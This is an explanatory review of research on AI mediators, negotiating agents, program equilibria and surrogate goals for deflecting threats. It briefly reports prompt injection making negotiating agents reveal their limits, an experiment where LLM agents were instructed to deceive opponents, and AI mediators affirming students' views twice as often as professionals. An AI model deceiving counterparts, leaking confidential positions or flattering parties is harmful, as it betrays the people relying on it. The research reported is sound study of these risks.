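
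Casella and colleagues suggest mediation rules that give the parties a clear reason to accept a settlement instead of leaving them indifferent. Such rules would produce fewer settlements in theory but might produce more in practice, though the researchers did not test this.

### Agreeing on a statement

The best-known AI mediator from before 2025 is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and co-authors presented in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. The system then drafts several group statements and ranks them by predicting how much each member would like them (Bergen and Kraus, 2026, *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*). The members criticise the top-ranked draft, and the system revises it.

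Group members preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of comparisons. The human mediators were other participants in the study, so the result does not show how the system would compare with professionals. Members' opinions also moved closer together, which did not happen when they exchanged views directly.

But people give up little by endorsing a statement. The buyer and seller of the machine could both agree that the price should reflect its condition and still disagree about whether to trade at 45 or 95. Participants in a discussion also have little reason to misstate their opinions, whereas a bargainer can gain by exaggerating what it needs. The Habermas Machine study therefore tested whether AI can find words that people with different opinions accept, not whether it can settle a conflict of interests.

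### Language models in live disputes

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) studied something closer to a real settlement. A buyer and seller had fallen out over a basketball jersey and had to agree on a refund, apologies and the negative reviews they had posted about each other. Online workers played the 164 sellers, and GPT-4o played every buyer. Each dispute had either no mediator, another online worker as mediator, or an AI mediator based on GPT-5. Sellers could earn a bonus of up to $3, depending on how well the deal met the priorities they had stated beforehand, but got no bonus if either side walked away.

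| | Disputes | Ended in impasse |
|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | 55 | 47.3% |
| No mediator | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human mediator | 50 | 58.0% |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. To detect a real difference of seven percentage points reliably, the researchers would have needed about 800 disputes in each group.

Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell by about a quarter after the AI mediator intervened, but did not fall significantly after a human mediator did. When the two sides had very different priorities, they also seemed to gain more in total with the AI than with a human mediator, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.056). A plausible reason is that the AI proposed a trade-off, such as a refund in return for removing a review, at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Hale and Gratch did not show that these proposals caused the larger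 gains, and professional mediators would probably have proposed more trade-offs than the human mediators in the study did.

The experiment also did not test whether a mediator can get honest reports and keep secrets, which is the main difficulty in the theory. Both kinds of mediator could see each side's priorities and wrote to both sides in the same chat.

Bergen and Kraus tested the private part of mediation with 38 students, who were preparing for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Each student talked for 8–10 minutes with either a professional mediator or an AI system built on GPT-4o. Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups. The AI system inferred the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professionals.

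But 36.6% of the AI's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the professionals' messages. Students who talked to the AI rated the disputed issues slightly more important than before, by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, while those who talked to a professional rated them 0.36 points less important. An AI that privately tells each side its demands are reasonable may therefore make a settlement harder to reach. Bergen and Kraus reduced the AI's affirmation rate to 16.8% by changing the prompts. The students never negotiated with real roommates, so the study didn't test whether either kind of preparation leads to more agreements.

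In a broader test, *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared eight leading models as mediators in scenarios based on real conflicts. The best mediator closed only about a third of the gap between the consensus reached without a mediator and full consensus. For example, if the parties would have got 40% of the way to consensus by themselves, this mediator would have brought them to about 60%. Performance also varied sharply with the parties' emotions, cultural identity and bargaining stance, so a model that does well in one kind of dispute may do badly in another.

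### Can the weaker side trust an AI mediator?

Cost is one reason a weaker party might want an AI mediator. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 human mediators in which 34% skipped substantive conversations before the main session in civil cases and 61% in family cases. An AI system could hold these conversations with both sides at once.

Confidentiality could also make AI mediators useful when AI agents do the bargaining. Erdogan and colleagues scored agreements between agents from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal division. Agents built on Grok 4.7 averaged 0.71 when they knew only whether a worthwhile price existed, but 0.17 when they knew each other's exact limits. The researchers point out that a market designer could instead give the exact limits to a mediator, which could use them to work out a deal without revealing them.

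The weaker side may reasonably doubt that an AI mediator will keep what it says secret. A company stores the conversation, and the other side could try prompt injection, which has already made negotiating agents reveal their limits. The risk is smaller if the model that interviews one party never has access to what the other has said, as in Bergen and Kraus's system. A separate program could then receive only a short report from each interview and use published rules to choose which terms to recommend, like the computer in the laboratory. That program couldn't leak the conversations, but each recommendation would still reveal a little, and the parties would still have to trust whoever ran the program.

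Such a program could also quit more easily when its rules required it. When half the players were strong, the student mediators quit in only 36% of cases where both players claimed to be strong, compared with 50% under the best rules.

An AI mediator may also favour whichever side expresses itself better. A model that tends to affirm what it reads may give more weight to a polished argument, and a large company can write one more easily than a customer with a faulty product. None of the mediation experiments above tested this, but Hale and Gratch warn that models learn human biases from their training text, which could keep a mediator from being neutral.

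In the theoretical model, eloquence makes no difference because each party reports only "strong" or "weak". A real mediator could reduce the effect of eloquence by asking both sides the same questions and basing its terms on their answers instead of their arguments. It would lose some information, but follow-up questions could help a less articulate party explain what it needs. Developers could also test a mediator for bias towards the more eloquent party by giving it the same facts in plain and polished language and checking whether its recommendation changes. Human mediators may have the same bias, but it is harder to measure because they can't repeat the same dispute many times with no memory of it.

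The objection that the stronger side may choose the mediator is harder to answer. In the example above, a strong party gets 54 on average from direct talks and 52.5 from the best neutral mediator, so it has a reason to avoid mediation or to insist on a mediator that favours it. A retailer that provides the AI mediator for its customers' complaints could write rules that look neutral but rarely recommend a refund.

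The two sides could choose a mediator together. In *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests of cooperation between AI agents, each player proposes a mediator. The players vote for every proposal they approve of, and a random draw settles any tie. If each of two sides approved only its own proposal, they would have equal chances in the draw, however unequal they were. A side could win outright if the other side also approved its proposal. These mediators choose moves for the players who delegate to them instead of recommending terms, but the same vote could select a mediator that recommends terms.

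Voting protects the weaker side only if the stronger one has to accept the result. Without a settlement, a strong party in the example expects 52.5 from a fight and a weak one expects 17.5, so the strong party can threaten to leave unless it gets the mediator it wants. A court or regulator could prevent this by requiring a jointly chosen mediator, but the mediation would then depend on that outside body's power to enforce the requirement.

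Even a mediator that both sides trust may harm people outside the dispute. The American company RealPage combined private data from competing landlords to recommend rents, and regulators worry that such intermediaries help competitors share information they should keep to themselves. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) examines when competing firms would report honestly to such an intermediary. Each firm gains if its rivals charge more, so it is tempted to send whatever report raises the prices recommended to them. The intermediary can offset this temptation by giving a firm better information about what its rivals will do when it sends the report that lowers those prices.

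In their model of price competition, this never works if each firm's secret is its costs. A firm with high costs wants to charge a high price itself but gains less when its rivals do, because it earns less on each sale. It can work if the secret is the demand for each firm's product and the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. No firm is then worse off than without the intermediary. The calculation covers only the firms' profits, not whether their customers would gain or lose.

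## Can commitments and transparency make conflict less harmful?

A mediator can recommend a settlement but cannot make either side keep to it. Parties that can bind themselves avoid this problem. The rising country that promised its rival 0.7 of the prize in both years could have prevented a war if its promise had been binding. But the same ability lets a party lock in an extreme demand. Suppose the seller of the machine shows the buyer a signed contract to pay a third party 1,000 if the machine sells for less than 95. The buyer's best option is now to pay 95, for a gain of 5 instead of 30.

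The buyer could sign a similar contract never to pay more than 45. If both sign on the same morning, no price satisfies both contracts, and they lose the whole surplus of 60.

### Incompatible commitments

Game theorists study this problem with the game of *chicken*. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs (A's first):

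| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **A swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

In chicken, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. If A visibly throws out the steering wheel, A can no longer swerve, so B should swerve and take 1 instead of −9. Each driver wants to be the first to throw out the wheel. If both do it before either sees that the other has, they crash.

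The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, lists incompatible commitments among the reasons such systems might fight even if each served its principal faithfully. It describes an experiment with learning algorithms that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. When agents from separate training runs of these algorithms played a game with two good outcomes, each favouring a different side, they often ended up with a result worse for both. The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, so it does not test whether agents can agree on which outcome to choose.

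In a game of chicken, transparency can help or hurt. Drivers who watch each other closely are less likely to throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, which would leave neither able to swerve. But throwing out the wheel only helps a driver if the other can see it, so being watched also gives drivers a reason to do it.

### Programs that read each other

Commitments are less dangerous when they depend on what the other side has committed to. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate, and a player who switched to a different program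 would face defection.

Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If A submitted anything else, B's program would defect and A would get at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. Tit-for-tat can punish a defection only in later rounds, but these programs sustain cooperation in a single round because each reads the other's code before either moves. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program to papers from the 1980s.

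Cooperation is only one possible result. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Matching programs can even enforce a lopsided deal. Suppose they use a shared random draw so that both cooperate 40% of the time and only B cooperates the other 60%. A then averages 4.2 and B averages 1.2, but B has no reason to submit a different program, because it would get at most 1.

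With strong enough powers of commitment, players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could guarantee for itself, but they still have to agree on which one. If each insists on a program that enforces its favourite division, they are again playing a game like chicken.

### Why identical code is too strict

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against one that differs by a single blank line. Two companies that write their programs separately would therefore almost never cooperate, even if both wanted to. Later programs address this by responding to how the other program will behave.

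In one approach, programs decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs about each other's behavior. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) developed this approach with mathematical logic, and Andrew Critch and colleagues later studied a version called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. No program can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates, provided the proof system never proves anything false.

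Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each waits for a proof that the other will cooperate. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If a short enough proof of P exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can therefore prove that if P is provable, then P is true. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove this about P can also prove P.

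In another approach, a program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the simulated program may start a simulation of its own, but the chain ends after 20 programs on average, when one cooperates outright and all the others copy it. A program that always defects would get 5 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, whereas it would get 3 by always cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a difficulty with three players, where each program would have to simulate two others and the number of simulations would almost double at every level.

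These methods have proved hard to use on strangers' programs. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's code. Attempts to analyse that code went so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random. A language model would be far harder to analyse than a short program, because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. Players also have to know that the code they read is the code that will run.

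Less complete information may still help. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that receive only partial information about their opponents, such as which family of models they belong to. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, with more transparency, equilibria could sustain more cooperation, and more cooperation emerged as successful programs spread. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies players that learn only how similar their opponent is to them. A more recent experiment, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), reports that signals of similarity can induce cooperation between language models.

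### Revealing a secret to someone who cannot exploit it

Program equilibrium deals with the temptation to defect, but many disputes depend on private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend the idea to parties with secrets. In their example, a country wants to prove its strength but can't do so without exposing a weakness.

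Suppose countries 1 and 2 dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war, whoever wins. Country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so it will accept no less than 60 if strong and 20 if weak. Country 1 thinks the army is weak with probability 0.8. Offering 60 would avoid war and leave country 1 with 40. Offering 20 would leave it with 80 if the army is weak and an expected 20 from war if the army is strong, which averages 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68. Country 1 therefore offers 20, and war follows if country 2 is strong.

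A strong country 2 could let inspectors see its army, but they would also learn which of two sites is poorly defended. If country 1 attacks that site, it gains 5 and country 2 loses 15. If country 1 attacks the other site, it loses 10. Country 1 will not attack without knowing which site is weak, but it will after an inspection. Country 2 would then get 60 from the settlement and lose 15 in the attack, leaving it with 45. It expects 60 from war, so it refuses the inspection.

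DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is *conditional disclosure*. Country 2 commits to admitting inspectors only if country 1 has committed not to use what the inspectors learn for an attack, and to offer 70 if the army proves strong. Country 2 then gets 70 instead of 60, and country 1 gets 30 instead of the 20 it could expect from war.

They prove that with such commitments, any feasible outcome, including one that wastes nothing, can be an equilibrium if each party expects at least as much as it could get while the others punished it for refusing. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that parties can't prove how much they value something, and here they can.

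Two parties that will each disclose only if the other does could wait for each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton first avoid this by making each commitment conditional on the exact commitments of the others, but this approach is as fragile as matching code. They then construct programs that use the simulation method instead and have a small chance of going ahead unconditionally.

Inspectors can count tanks but can't measure how much a buyer wants a machine. A seller's AI agent could show the minimum price in its instructions, but a seller who would accept 40 may have told the agent 55. DiGiovanni and Clifton say current systems lack the abilities their model requires, and they present the model as an upper limit on how well rational parties could cooperate without a mediator.

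### Language models with visible strategies

Programs no longer have to analyse each other with proofs, because a language model can read the code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked 12 models to read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. However, the strategies came from a public library, and their programmers were not trying to fool a reader.

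In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for two games. In each of ten stages, two agents submitted programs that could read each other's code, then could revise them after seeing the results. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive the opponent where that would help.

The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. All three types earned the most against the cooperative agents, which lost a moderate amount to the other two. In a simulation of which types would spread in the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. In the other game, where agents collected coins on a grid, those that simply maximised their payoff took over.

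It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from visible code. Each pair of programs played ten rounds, so ordinary reciprocity could also sustain cooperation, and the main results include no comparison with hidden code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and later relied more on the record of play, much as tit-for-tat does.

Glass tested strategies written in plain English instead of code. In his game, one player, the dictator, either shares 60 equally with the other or takes it all. Each player's strategy is a short document describing how the player would decide as dictator, and Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and applies the dictator's. In the main tournament, each of the nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself. The winning strategy shared with any player that would share with it. Always taking came last, because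 only the strategy that always shared would share with it.

Glass gave players diminishing returns from money, so that one share received made up for about five shares given, and players lost little by being generous. Seven of the nine strategies were also conditional, so the selfish one had few players to exploit. The dictator had complete power within a round, but every strategy played the weak role as often as the strong one. The tournament therefore does not test what a permanently stronger party would do, and such a party would have less reason to care whether others approved of its strategy.

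### Moving threats to a harmless target

Commitments may still clash, but the parties can try to make the clash less harmful. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests giving an agent an extra goal that is meaningless in itself, in the hope that others will threaten this *surrogate goal* instead of what the agent's principal cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

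Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless its owner leaves the local market. Suppose the owner has instructed an AI agent to treat the rival burning $100 as exactly as bad as the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs the same to carry out and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and the rival goes ahead, the rival loses $100 and the business is unharmed.

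Suppose that the principal would lose 30 by conceding to a threat and 100 from the real harm if the rival carried out the threat. The agent gives in to half of all threats, and the rival carries out 40% of those the agent refuses. The rival therefore carries out 20% of all threats, for an expected loss of 20 per threat. Concessions add an average of 15, for a total of 35. If the rival targets the surrogate goal instead, the principal loses only the 15 from concessions. The rival still gains as much from concessions and spends as much on carrying out threats as before.

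The agent decides whether to concede as if the harm were real, so the surrogate goal does not improve the principal's bargaining position or make the principal harder to intimidate.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised this idea in 2022. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however they would have played the original. Most agreements are not safe. If two drivers agree to both swerve, they avoid a crash and get 3 each, but a driver who was sure the other would swerve expected 5 and has no reason to agree.

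Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how the drivers could do better. In their version of chicken, B has a third option, to concede, which gives A 8 and B nothing whatever A does. B would never choose this in the original game, because swerving is always better. Now each driver writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both commit in advance to act on the result:

| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | What they do | New payoffs |
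|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |
| A "dare", B "swerve" | 5, 1 | B concedes and A pays B 3 | 5, 3 |
| A "swerve", B "dare" | 1, 5 | B concedes and A pays B 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | B concedes and A pays B 4 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The drivers face the same choice with less at stake, so they should write what they would have done on the road. Whatever they write, neither ends up worse off than they would have been on the road. They can't remove the crash entirely, because if writing "dare" were harmless, both would write it.

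The assumption that players behave the same way in both games is reasonable for a program that calculates expected payoffs. It is less certain for people, who may take more risks when the worst result is −2 instead of −9.

This approach also requires binding commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses commitments that the other side can verify afterwards, so players do not need to read each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) instead uses programs that read each other. If their original choices would clash, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both. In experiments on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between players made safe improvements possible substantially more often than earlier methods did.

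### Surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published a test of whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. Each of their 101 scenarios has a real threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in a directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money that the rumours would have cost it. The researchers compared four methods:

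- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one;
- *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further, in this case on examples of the desired responses;
- three separate prompts, which have the model detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as the corresponding real threat, and respond to the rewritten version;
- the same three steps, with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

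The aim was to make a model give in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the real one. Fine-tuning came closest, the three-step method did nearly as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. A model that knows a threat is harmless may be less likely to give in. The three-step method avoids this because the model that responds sees only the rewritten threat.

The researchers also checked whether the surrogate goal affected behaviour elsewhere. An agent should not start campaigning against burning banknotes in an art installation, for instance. In 1,216 scenarios without threats, they measured how much each method changed the model's probability of acting to stop money from being burned:

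| Method | Approximate change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5 |
| Simple prompt, model reasons first | just over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | 9 |
| Simple prompt, no reasoning | more than 10 |

The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, mostly because the model refused to answer more often. The other methods had little or no such effect. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall, but with GPT-3.5 it produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to rewrite the threat.

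The models were old by the time the results appeared. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and the other models they tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Newer models may follow the simple prompt better.

The agents were also limited to giving in or refusing. A real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. More importantly, nobody in the experiment had to choose which threat to make, so the results show that a model can treat two threats alike but not that a threatener would choose the harmless one.

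### Would a threatener choose the surrogate?

A threatener will target the surrogate goal only if it believes the agent cares about that goal. It has good reason to doubt this, because the principal loses 30 if the agent gives in to a surrogate threat and nothing if the agent refuses. Once the threat arrives, the principal would therefore like to overrule the agent and refuse. The commitment has to be binding, so that the principal can't overrule it, and visible to the threatener.

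Even a threatener that believes the commitment may not switch to threatening the surrogate goal. If both threats have the same downsides for the threatener and work equally often, it has no reason to prefer the surrogate. In practice the downsides will often differ, and the target may not know by how much. Baumann describes this private information as a key obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. His later paper, *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), models a threatener that knows better than its target how much carrying out each threat would hurt the threatener's reputation.

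Suppose the threatener gains 30 from a concession, and burning money would cost it 20. With the earlier probabilities, a surrogate threat earns it 0.5 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = 11 on average. If carrying out the real threat would cost it only 15, that threat earns 12 on average, so the threatener will prefer it. The agent could make the surrogate more attractive by giving in to it 55% of the time. The threatener would then carry out 18% of its surrogate threats and earn 12.9 on average. But this also rewards threateners that would have settled for 11, and may encourage others to start making threats.

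Oesterheld and colleagues mention that the agent could instead give in less often to real threats. If it gave in 45% of the time, a real threat would earn this threatener only 10.2, so it would switch to threatening the surrogate goal. But some threateners may not know about the surrogate goal or may ignore it. They would carry out 22% of their threats instead of 20%, so the principal would suffer more real harm from them.

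Surrogate threats may also be more common because they are easier to make. Spreading false rumours about a restaurant can lead to a lawsuit, while burning one's own money may have few consequences. In the example, the principal loses an average of 15 from each surrogate threat and 35 from each real one. The principal is better off with the surrogate goal as long as all threats target the surrogate and their number grows by a factor of less than about 2.3.

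### Never giving in

A principal could instead commit its agent to refusing every threat. A threatener that believes this has nothing to gain, so a perfectly credible refusal could reduce the principal's losses to zero, whereas a surrogate goal still leaves it paying for concessions. But if someone makes a real threat anyway, the agent will refuse, and there is a 40% chance of losing 100:

| Policy | Cost of concessions | Cost of harm | Total per threat |
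|---|---|---|---|
| Give in half the time | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Give in half the time, threat targets surrogate | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Never give in | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Refusal is the worst of the three policies if it doesn't change the number of threats. It does better than a policy of giving in half the time if it deters at least one threat in eight, and better than a surrogate goal that works perfectly if it deters more than five in eight. Refusal therefore works better against threateners that calculate carefully and can see the commitment than against those that are angry, misinformed or already committed.

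A commitment to refuse threats can also clash with a commitment to carry out every threat, as when neither driver swerves in a game of Chicken. Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in surrogate goals because they don't make the threatener worse off, which gives it less reason to resist them. The principal also doesn't have to judge in advance whether a threat is likely.

The two policies are compatible, since an agent could refuse both real and surrogate threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that if such an agent met a threatener committed to following through, the result could be an easy and harmless act, such as pressing a button that does nothing. This would require the threatener to choose the harmless target, even though the agent would refuse either way.
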